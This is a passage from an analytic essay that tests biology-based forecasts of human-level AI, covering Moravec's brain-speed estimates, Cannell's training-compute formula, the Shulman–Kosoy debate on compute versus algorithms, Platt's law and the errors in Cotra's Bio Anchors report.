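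Whales are a harder case. The long-finned pilot whale has more than twice as many cortical neurons as a human and may have more synapses, but it matures about 50% faster, so its P is roughly at the human level. Cannell attributes the difference in ability partly to the whale's shorter training, but also to the open ocean being a poor learning environment and offering few opportunities to use tools. The last two factors are plausible, but the formula doesn't include them.

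Cannell says that he picked his cases semi-randomly for their importance, well before calculating anything, and that hundreds more would give the same result. But he picked only successful systems, which leaves out any that used a lot of computation and learned little. He also added the comparison with VPT in an edit, after a reader's comment. Still, he had argued in 2015 that deep learning would reach AGI once it matched the brain's total computation, so he did not invent the idea to fit the results of 2022.

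He thinks a forecasting model should be judged mainly by how well it fits the past, and he faults Cotra's Bio Anchors report for barely attempting such a fit. But he had not studied the report closely when he wrote, and he left readers to compare the two models themselves.

Most of the artificial systems with larger computation totals are also more recent, so they benefited from better algorithms and data as well as more computation. Their ranking alone can't show which of these made them more capable.

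### Shulman's argument from growth in inputs

Carl Shulman, co-author of the 2012 paper on rerunning evolution, defended the focus on computation without relying on evidence from animals. In a comment on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he described AI progress as the product of three inputs: computation, human research and time. Computation has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the labour going into AI and its supporting software has grown by only a few. He concluded that forecasters should model all three but give computation "pride of place", because it has changed most.

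Available computation has grown enormously. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* puts the speed of ENIAC, a general-purpose electronic computer built in 1946, at about 500 FLOP/s. At that speed, the 10^26 FLOP of a frontier training run would take about six million billion years. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

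Shulman also argued that some progress in software results from progress in hardware. Researchers with more computation can run more experiments, and some algorithms are only worth using on large machines.

Kosoy replied that knowledge can grow quickly even when labour grows slowly. Labour determines how fast algorithms improve, so "labor held constant is not the same as algorithms held constant". Suppose a fixed team of 100 researchers halves the computation needed for some task every year. After ten years, the task needs about a thousandth of the original computation, although the team has not grown. Someone who compared only how much each input had grown would attribute none of this improvement to the researchers.

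Shulman accepted that two inputs that rise together can't be separated by their trends alone, but he thought other evidence could separate them:

- experiments that run old software on new hardware and new software on old hardware, including some with chess engines;
- events that changed hardware but not software, such as the mid-2000s, when shrinking transistors stopped making chips much faster, and the arrival of graphics chips that could do general computing;
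- data on whether computation or labour better predicts the results of individual research papers.

He said that these tended to credit hardware with more of the improvement than software, measured in orders of magnitude.

Kosoy doubted that this claim could pass some obvious tests. She asked whether alpha-beta pruning, a classic method for searching through possible moves, could match AlphaGo with any reasonable advantage in computation. She also asked whether chatbots in the style of ELIZA, a 1960s program that followed simple scripts, could ever compete with GPT-3.

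Mark Xu, another commenter, suggested that each algorithm has a range in which more computation helps, beyond which the returns fall steeply. At small scales, an old method may do almost as well as a new one. New algorithms matter mainly because they let performance keep rising after the old ones stop improving. On this view, researchers find a suitable method fairly soon after the computation becomes available, and a forecaster can extrapolate from computation without knowing the method in advance.

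Kosoy saw that this defence could justify biological anchors as upper bounds, but found it suspicious that the same relation between computation and performance would hold across very different algorithms. She also pointed out that it does not support Cotra's neural-network anchors, because if modern algorithms stop improving with scale before networks reach the brain's size, their successors might need completely different amounts of computation.

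Later research has partly supported Xu's picture. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that many past improvements to language models gave larger benefits at larger scales. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a network for each input. The design might cut the computation needed by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10^20 FLOP, but by a factor of 4 in one of 10^25. Such a gain needs both the idea and the hardware, so dividing the credit between them is partly arbitrary.

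Readers of *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* debated the finding that two changes of this kind account for 91% of measured algorithmic progress. One thought this meant software would improve slowly if hardware stopped growing, which supports Shulman's view. Another replied that if two ideas contributed so much, nobody can know how much a third will contribute, which is closer to Kosoy's worry.

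Shulman's ranking of the inputs is less certain than his point that they interact. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that algorithms now contribute perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress, more than larger training runs and spending on data combined. But it also counts computation for experiments as a source of better algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that much of what researchers have measured as better algorithms may be better data, an input that Shulman did not list separately.

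### Models trained on more than a human childhood

Since 2023, developers have trained models with more computation than Cannell's figure for a human childhood, so his formula can be tested on cases he did not know about when he proposed it. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice his figure, and that xAI's Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26. The largest known training run, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or fifty times his figure.

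Some published estimates of training computation can't be used to test the formula, because Epoch AI inferred them from the models' benchmark scores when developers disclosed too little. Using them to show that computation predicts scores would be circular. The GPT-4 and Grok-3 estimates don't have this problem, because they are based on the hardware and the length of training.

GPT-4 was less capable than the formula implies. It had more training computation than a person gets by age 30, and its command of language and breadth of knowledge were impressive, but it could not do the full range of human intellectual work. Cannell had allowed an uncertainty of about one order of magnitude in the human figure, a range that includes GPT-4's training computation but not Grok 4's.

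Grok 4 also did worse against its rivals than the formula implies. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives it 147.4 on an index that combines many benchmarks, GPT-5 150.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 149.9. These differences are small enough to be noise, but Grok 4 had the largest training run and should have had a clear lead. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports a suspicion that xAI lacked some of its rivals' algorithmic improvements.

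Evidence from 2026 supports the same conclusion. In December, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that this includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback. Some models therefore advanced the frontier with less than a fifth of Grok 4's computation.

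The strongest models may be exceptions. A reply to backslashN noted that the statement does not rule out that Claude Fable and Claude Mythos used more computation, and *Model size scaling in 2023 2031* guesses about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for Mythos 5. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 holds the record on Epoch AI's index, with a score of 174. If it also used far more computation than its predecessors, it would fit Cannell's ordering well.

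Capability also depends on how a developer uses the computation. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, does not reflect what the model learns from reinforcement learning. Kaplan's figures (summarised in Japanese in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究*, 2026) show that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart on the same index. By Anthropic's account, each Sonnet model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, so a large difference in computation is unlikely to explain their 10-point gap.

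Cannell can answer that he called P a constraint on capability, not a guarantee, and that he expected AGI to need new algorithms. But a constraint implies only that AI with too little computation will fall short of humans. The 75% forecast also requires some reason to expect that AI with enough computation will match them.

His dates are more robust than the formula. Epoch AI finds that the training computation of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, even if the human figure is 100 times too low, models would reach the required computation less than three years later. His range of dates for human-level AI began in 2026, so it is too early to tell whether his forecast was right.

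But the formula can't produce those dates from computation alone. It ranks brains and machines sensibly across 14 orders of magnitude, from roundworms to people. Frontier models differ by only one or two orders of magnitude, so better methods can outweigh the difference in computation. A forecaster could correct for this by using effective compute, but would then have to predict how fast methods will improve, which Yudkowsky said nobody could graph.

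## Machines that reached the brain's estimated speed

Computers passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed in the early 2000s, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky counts this as the first failure of forecasting from biology. The result shows that fast hardware is not enough, but it counts against Moravec's forecast only if he expected human-level AI as soon as computers reached that speed.

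### The retina and the synapse

Moravec wanted to know how much computation would do the brain's work, without first having to model each neuron. He began with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and robot-vision programs did similar work. He set out the calculation in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). The human retina has about 100 million neurons and a million output fibres. Each fibre reports edges and movement in one small patch of the image, about ten times a second. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes:

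100 × 10^6 × 10 = 10^9 instructions per second

Moravec then scaled his retina estimate up to the whole brain. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he estimated 10^13 operations per second, ten thousand times the figure for the retina. He recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that he had scaled by the number of neurons. In 1998 he scaled by volume instead, because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The brain's volume of 1,500 cubic centimetres is about 100,000 times the retina's, which gives 10^14 operations per second.

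Anders Sandberg questioned this step in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He argued that the retina is flat, regular and highly optimised, so it may be a poor guide to the dense network of the cortex. He also estimated that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neuron count gives at most 10^13. His own calculation used cortical columns, groups of about 100 neurons that he treated as single units. If there are 10^8 columns, each linked to 1% of the others, there are 10^14 links. At 100 signals a second each, these links carry 10^16 signals a second. Moravec replied that the final result of a computation matters, "not the fuss in doing it".

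Kurzweil used the kind of counting that Moravec rejected. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. That is 200,000 per second for each neuron, compared with 1,000 in Moravec's estimate of 10^14. Moravec accepted that 1,000 was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, but he was estimating how much computation efficient programs would need to reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Both estimates fall within the range that Carlsmith later found plausible.

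Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's speed against chess. IBM's Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Deep Blue's speed at chess was equivalent to about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, or a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would make the two about equal. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a different guess would have supported a different estimate of the brain's speed.

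### When the hardware arrived

Supercomputers had reached Moravec's figure of 10^13 operations per second by June 2002, when Japan's Earth Simulator took first place in the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers with a speed of 3.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s. The year usually quoted is 2008, which comes from a footnote in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* and is about six years too late. In 2008 IBM's Roadrunner became the first machine in the same ranking to reach 10^15 FLOP/s, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

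| Estimate for the brain (operations per second) | First passed by a leading supercomputer | Passed by hardware costing about $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 (Moravec, 1988) | 2002: Earth Simulator, 3.6 × 10^13 | 2017: a $699 graphics card, 1.1 × 10^13 |
| 10^14 (Moravec, 1998) | 2005: BlueGene/L, 1.4 × 10^14 | About 2020, at reduced precision |
| 2 × 10^16 (Kurzweil, 2001) | 2013: Tianhe-2, 3.4 × 10^16 | Not by 2023, the year Kurzweil predicted |

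These dates are approximate. Moravec counted general-purpose instructions, while the ranking measures floating-point arithmetic. Graphics cards are also fast only on work that can be split into many parallel parts. But a tenfold error would move most of the dates by only a few years.

Moravec likewise recalled that several supercomputers could do more than 10^13 operations per second by the early 2000s. In 2004, Virginia Tech reached that speed with 1,100 linked Macintosh computers that cost about $6 million. People building robots had no access to this computing power. Moravec's own company, Seegrid, was developing self-navigating vehicles with computers that ran at about 10^9 operations per second, which he compared to a guppy's brain.

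AI had only narrow skills when the first supercomputers reached 10^13 operations per second. Programs could play chess at world-champion level, read print and take dictation, but they could not reliably name the objects in an ordinary photograph. Neural networks had just become good at naming those objects when a supercomputer passed Kurzweil's figure in 2013. In 2017, when a home computer could reach Moravec's first estimate, AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked Go player but could only play Go. Broad ability with language came with GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023.

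### What Moravec predicted

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the fictional Moravec expects strong AI "in 2010 or thereabouts". Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments that this was uncharitable and probably a misreading. He traced it to a sentence in *Mind Children* where Moravec estimates that, if progress continued at the same rate, a machine capable of 10^13 operations per second would cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030. These predictions were about hardware, and both came true early.

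The book gives later dates for intelligent machines. Another commenter found "Human equivalence in 40 years" on page 68, which would be 2028. Two pages later, the book describes robots that will work beside people "in half a century", reasoning much better than humans and perceiving and moving about as well as humans do. Kirkus Reviews (1988) quotes the book's opening sentence, where Moravec says he expects robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, or by 2038.

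The passages from 1988 already include Moravec's later dates. This is evidence against Yudkowsky's suggestion that Moravec might have revised his forecast between 1988 and 1998, once the earlier one had begun to look less likely. The later dates also fit a schedule that Moravec published in *The Universal Robot* a few years after the book. He expected robots with the brainpower of a reptile between 2000 and 2010, robots that learn like a small mammal in the following decade, robots as smart as monkeys in the 2020s, and humanlike reasoning between 2030 and 2040.

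He also predicted that supercomputers would not produce human-level AI as soon as they were fast enough. In 1998 the largest machines were within a factor of a hundred of his estimate of the brain's speed, and he expected supercomputers a decade later to be more than powerful enough. But he saw no reason for anyone to use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when scientists needed it for simulations that nothing else could run. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected before 2030.

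Yudkowsky's version fits Moravec's earlier work better. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), Moravec argued that typical AI computers were about a million times too slow, that the gap could close in ten years, and that human equivalence might follow "perhaps by the next decade". He later explained in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* that this depended on a crash programme to connect millions of microprocessors. Updated versions of the essay predicted human competence in multimillion-dollar computers within twenty years, and *Mind Children* predicted it in $10,000 computers in forty. The early forecasts were never properly tested because nobody funded the crash programme, but the predicted dates kept getting later.

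In a 1998 reply to a reader, Moravec suggested an earlier date than he had in *Mind Children*. He said he was happy to work patiently "towards AI around 2020" instead of campaigning for a costly project that might bring it a few years sooner. Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* takes Moravec's prediction to be 2010 to 2020 and still treats it as impressive. Christiano's reading is much closer to *Mind Children*, which in 1988 predicted human-level machines between about 2028 and 2038.

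Moravec therefore did not claim that a fast enough supercomputer would be intelligent. But this does not answer Yudkowsky's objection to the method, since Moravec still used the brain's speed to predict when human-level AI would arrive, adding only the condition that computers of that speed be cheap.

### Training left out

One explanation for the delay is that Moravec estimated the computation needed to run a mind but left out the computation needed to produce one. A machine that ran at the brain's speed and learned as efficiently as a child would still take 32 years to complete Cotra's lifetime of computation.

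GPT-3 shows how large the omission could be. It has 175 billion parameters and uses about two operations per parameter, or 3.5 × 10^11 in total, to produce each word or fragment of a word. The Earth Simulator of 2002 was fast enough, in principle, to produce about 100 of these a second. But training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which the same machine would have needed about 260 years to perform. Tianhe-2, in 2013, could have done it in a little over 100 days at full speed.

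On this rough comparison, the need for training explains about eleven of the eighteen years between the Earth Simulator and GPT-3. It doesn't explain the other seven years or the gap in ability between GPT-3 and a human mind. Researchers did not publish the network design that GPT-3 uses until 2017, so for part of those seven years someone could have had the hardware without knowing what to train.

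Moravec's 1998 article describes factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as those inside the robots, that would train on large sets of examples and pass what they learned to every robot. A thousand times his figure for the brain is 10^17 operations per second, or about 3 × 10^24 in a year. That is ten times what GPT-3's training used and about a seventh of the estimate for GPT-4. But he based his dates on when a cheap computer could match the brain's running speed, not on this calculation.

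The omission of training is also easier to see in hindsight. A typical chess program in the 1980s searched through possible moves and had no separate training phase, so a forecaster had less reason to expect training to use most of the computation. Yudkowsky makes this point against people who think Moravec missed something obvious. If the methods of 1988 had remained the best, adding training to the estimate would not have made it more accurate.

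### Hardware that researchers could not afford

Moravec attributed AI's slow progress to researchers seldom having fast computers. From 1960 to 1990, computers in general became a hundred thousand times as powerful, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about a million instructions per second. Research groups moved from a few expensive machines to many cheap ones, and each new machine was about as fast as the last. After 1990, the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 million instructions per second by 1998. By then, robots were driving across the country, whereas in the 1980s they could not reliably cross a room.

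A more powerful computer did not always run a program much faster. In 1992 Moravec spent a sabbatical trying to run his robot-mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. The processors spent so much time exchanging data that he never got more than about 40 million instructions per second from the machine, twice the speed of his workstation.

Hanson asked whether progress depended on the average researcher's computer or on the fastest one any researcher could use. If it depended on the average computer, a government could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. Moravec answered with a simple model in which 1,000 researchers each cost $100,000 a year, and each has a computer that costs the same and runs at 10^8 instructions per second. If human-level AI needs 10^14 instructions per second and the cost of computing halves every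 year, their machines will be fast enough in year 20. If the employer keeps only ten researchers and gives each a $10 million machine, the machines will be fast enough in year 14.

Moravec doubted that ten people could do the necessary trial and error by then, because many discoveries depend on luck and more researchers have more chances to be lucky. Hanson pointed out that the model includes no estimate of how many trials AI needs, or of how quickly researchers can run them with a given amount of hardware. If any number of researchers could work together without losing efficiency, the best plan would be to stop research now and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Moravec's explanation therefore holds only if research needs many years of experiments on affordable machines.

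The rise of deep learning fits this account fairly well. AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that persuaded many researchers to adopt neural networks, was trained on two graphics cards made for video games. Supercomputers with more than ten times the power had existed for years, but few people could experiment on them. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, defended Moravec in the same terms in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. He described hardware as a prerequisite that lets research begin, and used Moravec's comparison with seeds, which take time to sprout.

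This explanation does not specify how long the delay should last, so a defender can always say that a few more years are needed. Kosoy noticed a further difficulty for people who think, as Xu had suggested, that researchers find good methods soon after the hardware arrives. If they do, the wait after hardware passed Moravec's threshold should be short, and in 2021 the argument should have implied that AGI was much less than thirty years away.

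### Machines with an insect's computation

Yudkowsky argues that the brain's speed was never relevant, because nobody knew how to use that much computation to make a mind. The absence of human-level AI in 2002 can't show whether he is right, since all three explanations predict it. In the part of the dialogue set in 1988, Yudkowsky proposes a better test, based on a simpler animal. If human engineers could match evolution once they had the same computation, the supercomputers of that time should have been better than they were at matching "the agility and vision of spiders".

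Moravec's conversion of 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron puts a housefly, with 100,000 neurons, at 10^8 instructions per second. The Cray 2, a leading supercomputer of the late 1980s, could do about 10^9. Moravec would say it didn't show a housefly's abilities because nobody connected one to a robot. That explanation no longer applied by the end of the 1990s, since *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* puts the personal computers of 1999 level with insect nervous systems.

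Moravec thought the robots of the time passed this test. Navlab, a self-driving van at Carnegie Mellon University, had about as much computation as a housefly by his measure and could follow roads on long trips. He described 10^6 instructions per second as enough to track a white line, 10^7 as enough to follow a more complex patch of an image, and 10^8 as enough to follow a road. These results are evidence that more computation brought new abilities, but they don't show that Navlab matched a fly. Moravec compared the robots with animals on tasks the robots could do. A fly can't follow a motorway, but it can fly through clutter, land on a ceiling, find food and escape a swatting hand.

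His next target was a clearer test because he set it in advance. *The Universal Robot* describes a machine with 10^9 operations per second and roughly the brainpower of a reptile, due between 2000 and 2010. With the right software, it would clean bathrooms, weed a lawn and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients. Home vacuum robots appeared by 2005, as he had predicted in 1998. By 2010, an ordinary laptop was faster than the computer he had specified for his general-purpose robot, but nobody was selling such a robot.

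This failure is harder to explain by a lack of training or cheap hardware. Moravec describes insects as largely hardwired from birth, with a genome large enough to specify all their connections, so most of what a fly can do does not depend on a long period of learning. The hardware was cheap, and researchers had used it for a decade. They lacked an equivalent of the fly's inherited wiring, which is a form of knowledge about how to build a controller. One could count evolution's search as the missing training, but the training requirement would then be far larger than anything Moravec considered.

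Differences between robot and animal bodies complicate the comparison. An animal has light, strong muscles and thousands of sensors. There is also little commercial demand, since few companies would pay for a robot that behaved like a lizard. In the 1998 preface, Moravec recalled that the first firms to sell cleaning and transport robots had failed because customers did not want their products. Simulating a worm avoids some of these problems because its body can be simulated too. At Moravec's rate, the 302 neurons of *C. elegans* would need only about 300,000 instructions per second, a speed that computers had nearly reached by the late 1950s. Yet nobody had a convincing simulation of the worm when Carlsmith wrote in 2020. Moravec's rate is probably too low for so few neurons, since he meant it for groups of about a thousand. But computers were so much faster by 2020 that a lack of processing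 speed is an unlikely explanation for the missing simulation.

### Speed as a precondition

These cases refute the idea that matching a brain's speed is enough. They also refute a more careful claim that Yudkowsky attributes to Moravec's side, that human engineers can match biology if they have 10 to 100 times as much computation. For the running speed of a human brain, that means at most 10^15 operations per second, which Roadrunner reached in 2008. The more careful claim can still be true only if the extra computation is allowed for training as well.

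The weaker claim, that AI was unlikely to match people while its computers were far slower than brains, has held up much better. In 1978 Moravec's program for steering a robot by television camera took several minutes to process each image, so he often needed hours to find out whether a change had helped. He could not test many of the improvements he wanted to try because they would have made the program ten or a hundred times slower. Commercial programs that read printed text became good when widely available computers reached about 10^7 instructions per second, and programs that could learn unusual typefaces followed at 10^8.

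The precondition is only rough. Deep Blue beat the best human chess player with a thirtieth of the computing speed Moravec estimated for the brain. GPT-3 can write ten word fragments a second, faster than most people speak, using 3.5 × 10^12 operations per second, about a third of the lower figure from 1988. Neither system had a person's full range of abilities, but both matched or exceeded people at particular tasks with less computation than the anchor suggests.

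In the 1970s, Moravec disagreed with John McCarthy, who ran the Stanford laboratory where Moravec worked. McCarthy thought that existing computers, at about a million instructions per second, were already fast enough for human-level AI and lacked only the right programs. Yudkowsky's textbook from the future, with its AI on a 1995 home computer, would partly support McCarthy's view in principle. But researchers had no such textbook, and over decades they found that sight and movement needed far more computation than they had. Moravec's estimate of a millionfold gap was a better guide for them.

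## Whether the forecasting record is as poor as claimed

Yudkowsky writes in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that people, not just Moravec, keep trying to use biology to predict when AI will arrive, and that "it's never worked". Checking this requires knowing what each forecaster predicted and for when. Most of the predicted dates are still in the future.

### Platt's law

Yudkowsky relies partly on a joke by the writer Charles Platt, who said that any AI forecast puts strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 report gave a rounded median of 2050, exactly thirty years later. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that thirty years sounds reasonable to forecasters, whatever method they use.

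The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge cited the law in a 1993 speech, in whose abstract he predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Yudkowsky suspects that Vinge chose the number as a joke at his own expense. He thinks Vinge gave his real forecast later in the speech, when he said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

The law can be tested by fitting a straight line to past forecasts:

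predicted year = a + b × (year of the forecast)

The predicted date moves a year later every year if b is 1, as in Platt's law, and stays the same if b is 0. Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI forecasting, fitted such a line to a collection of predictions from AI Impacts and posted the result under *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. With all the predictions included, the line did not match Platt's law well. It implied that a forecast made in 2020 should put human-level AI more than thirty years away.

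Barnett warned that a few very distant predictions can shift such a line considerably. When he excluded predictions later than 2100, a cut-off he called arbitrary, the match was much better and the median forecast was 25 years ahead. The cut-off may explain part of the improvement, because it restricts recent forecasts the most. It allows forecasts up to 140 years ahead if they were made in 1960, but only 80 years ahead if they were made in 2020.

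Karnofsky had guessed before the calculation that the trend would not follow Platt's law closely. He added that readers of the same report, himself included, had medians far from thirty years. He would have accepted a milder complaint, that it is suspicious for Bio Anchors to give the same range of "a few decades" as earlier forecasts. Alexander was undecided in *Biological Anchors*. He thought predicted dates had moved later by roughly a year per year since 1960, but not obviously since 1980, and he could not say whether Cotra's 32 years was far enough from Barnett's 25 to clear her of that suspicion.

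Even if forecasters had always put human-level AI the same number of years away, that would not prove they were biased. If AI had the same chance of arriving every year, a rational forecaster would always give the same waiting time. For example, a constant chance of 2.3% a year gives a median wait of thirty years, whether the forecast is made in 1960 or 2020. This explanation doesn't work for people who forecast from computation. On their theory, the remaining gap in computation shrinks as computers improve, so their predicted dates should stay roughly the same.

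### Studies of past predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The most common prediction was 15 to 25 years ahead, somewhat sooner than Platt's thirty years. They also reported that experts contradicted one another and that their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts, or from past predictions that had failed.

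The comparison with non-experts was wrong because of a spreadsheet error, which Grace (2016) identified in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. Armstrong and Sotala both agreed. People still cite the original finding as evidence that AI researchers have no special knowledge about timing, but it no longer supports that claim.

AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* reaches a milder conclusion, that AI predictions are less reliable than many other kinds but may still be fairly informative. The only substantial biases it considers plausible are that optimists are more likely to become AI researchers and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published, both of which would skew predictions towards early dates. Donald Michie's survey of computer scientists in the early 1970s suggests that such biases matter, because most respondents did not expect human-level AI by 2014, while the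 best-known public predictions of the period were for much earlier.

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, studied well-known cases in more detail. They found that experts were generally overconfident and judged dates poorly, but that models did better than expert judgement. This somewhat supports forecasters who write down a calculation, as Moravec and Cotra did, over those who simply name a year.

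### The forecasts based on computation

The lists of failed forecasts that circulate in this debate contain errors. Alexander says Moravec and Kurzweil each predicted AI 22 years ahead, but the years he uses, 2010 and 2023, were their predictions for when the hardware would be available. Kurzweil's date for machine intelligence was 2029, and in 2002 he publicly bet that by then a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for a human in conversation. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, published an estimate centred on about 2028.

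| Forecaster | Year made | Date given | Event | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1978 | Perhaps the following decade, given a crash programme | Human equivalence | Nobody funded the programme |
| Moravec | 1988 | About 2028 to 2038 | Human-level robots | Date not reached |
| Vinge | 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | Superhuman intelligence | Four years left |
| Yudkowsky | 1999 | 2020 | AI that improves itself far beyond human level | Failed |
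| Kurzweil | 2002 | 2029 | Passing the Turing test | Date not reached |
| Legg | 2011 | About 2028 | Human-level AI | Date not reached |
| Cotra | 2020 | Median 2052 | Transformative AI | Date not reached; she had moved to 2040 by 2022 |

The only clear failure in the table is Yudkowsky's own forecast, which he mentions in the essay, with some reluctance, as another case of the method not working. No forecast of this kind has yet come true, so in that sense the method has never worked, but most of the predicted dates have not arrived. The forecasts from 1988 onwards that name a central date or range were for dates 17 to 50 years ahead, so they don't closely follow a thirty-year rule either.

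These are forecasts that people remembered, and the list would look different if it included every forecast made by extending a graph of computing power. Moravec's predicted dates also slipped, which counts somewhat against the method.

### Moravec against the alternatives of his time

Karnofsky's praise for Moravec, whose prediction he took to be 2010 to 2020, depends on the standard of comparison. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* compares him with how well people usually forecast, decades ahead, a technology that nobody knows how to build and that would far exceed anything in existence. The main alternative in 1988 was the ordinary view that human-level AI was nowhere close and could be ignored.

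If AI reaches human level in 2035, a forecast of 2015 would be 20 years too early, while a forecast made in 1988 that it would take two centuries would be 153 years too late. Karnofsky adds that the sooner someone now expects AI, the more accurate Moravec's forecast should seem to them, so Yudkowsky should be more impressed by it than he is. The argument is even stronger with the dates Moravec actually published in 1988, because 2035 falls within his range.

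But this argument depends on when AI arrives, and someone who expects AI in 2150 has no reason to accept it. It also doesn't show that estimating the brain's speed made Moravec's forecast any better. A person who followed Platt's law in 1988 would have said 2018 without using any neuroscience, and would have done about as well as the Moravec forecast that Karnofsky defends. Karnofsky himself says that none of this is an argument that Bio Anchors is correct. He wants to show only that resembling Moravec's forecast is not embarrassing.

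### Where Bio Anchors went wrong

Much of the period covered by Cotra's forecast is still ahead, but six years is long enough to check the trends she fed into it. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander reports that effective compute has grown about 10.7-fold a year, against the 3.6-fold that Cotra and Tom Davidson expected. Davidson's 2023 successor to her model added the effect of AI speeding up AI research. Alexander takes the comparison from an analysis by John Crox, who used measurements from Epoch AI.

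The observed growth is the product of two factors. Each year, developers have had about 3.6 times as much physical computation for a training run, and better algorithms have made each operation about three times as productive. (Cotra expected total growth of 3.6 times a year, which matches the first factor only by coincidence.) Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and chip prices. Their main error was expecting algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, when the real figure was about 200%. Measured in orders of magnitude, this error accounts for roughly three-quarters of the gap between the expected 3.6 and the observed 10.7. They also left out that training runs tend to get longer, which was a smaller error.

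Her figure comes from a study of image classifiers by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which measured how much computation newer models needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. Alexander explains that later research found the apparent pace of progress can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet had become easy by 2019, and methods improve faster on the hardest problems of the day.

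The effect on the date is large. Cotra's most heavily weighted anchor, the medium-horizon network, has a median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP, about 11.5 orders of magnitude above GPT-3. With constant growth from 2020:

- at 3.6 times a year, 11.5 / log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 21 years, or 2041;
- at 10.7 times a year, 11.5 / log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 11 years, or 2031.

Correcting only the assumption about algorithms gives about 2032. If Cotra had used the classifier study's rate without slowing it down, the answer would have been 2037, so most of the error came from the study and the rest from her adjustment. Constant growth is still an optimistic assumption. Crox estimates that spending on training can keep growing at its present pace only until about 2030, after which the next generation of data centres would cost each company hundreds of billions of dollars.

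### Crox's recalculation

Alexander writes that Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model and got AGI in 2030. However, the calculation itself, in *Takeoff speeds update*, moves the date when AI could automate the whole economy from 2040 to late 2034. It does so by correcting the growth rates, which were expected to be about 2.5-fold but were observed to be 12-fold.

The rest of the shift comes from a much lower target. Davidson had assumed that full automation would need 10^36 FLOP with the algorithms of 2022. Crox started instead from existing systems, estimating that the best models of late 2024 had about 10^27 effective FLOP and could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. In Davidson's model, automating all tasks takes six orders of magnitude more compute than automating 1% of them, so Crox's starting point implies a target of about 2 × 10^32. The lower target alone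 moves the date to 2032, and both changes together move it to late 2028. After allowing for slower growth and for other estimates of what current systems can do, Crox arrived at an average of 2030.

Crox calls the second change debatable, and the 2.5% is hard to support with data. He based it partly on tests in which models matched people who had spent about four hours on a research problem. In his three scenarios, AI automates every task in 2026, in 2027 to 2028, or in 2035. Less than a month of 2026 is left and AI has not done this, so the earliest date is almost certainly wrong.

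### Vindication or irrelevance

Alexander thinks the anchors have held up well, because the model gives dates that match what many people now expect once one or two inputs are corrected. He admits this may be luck.

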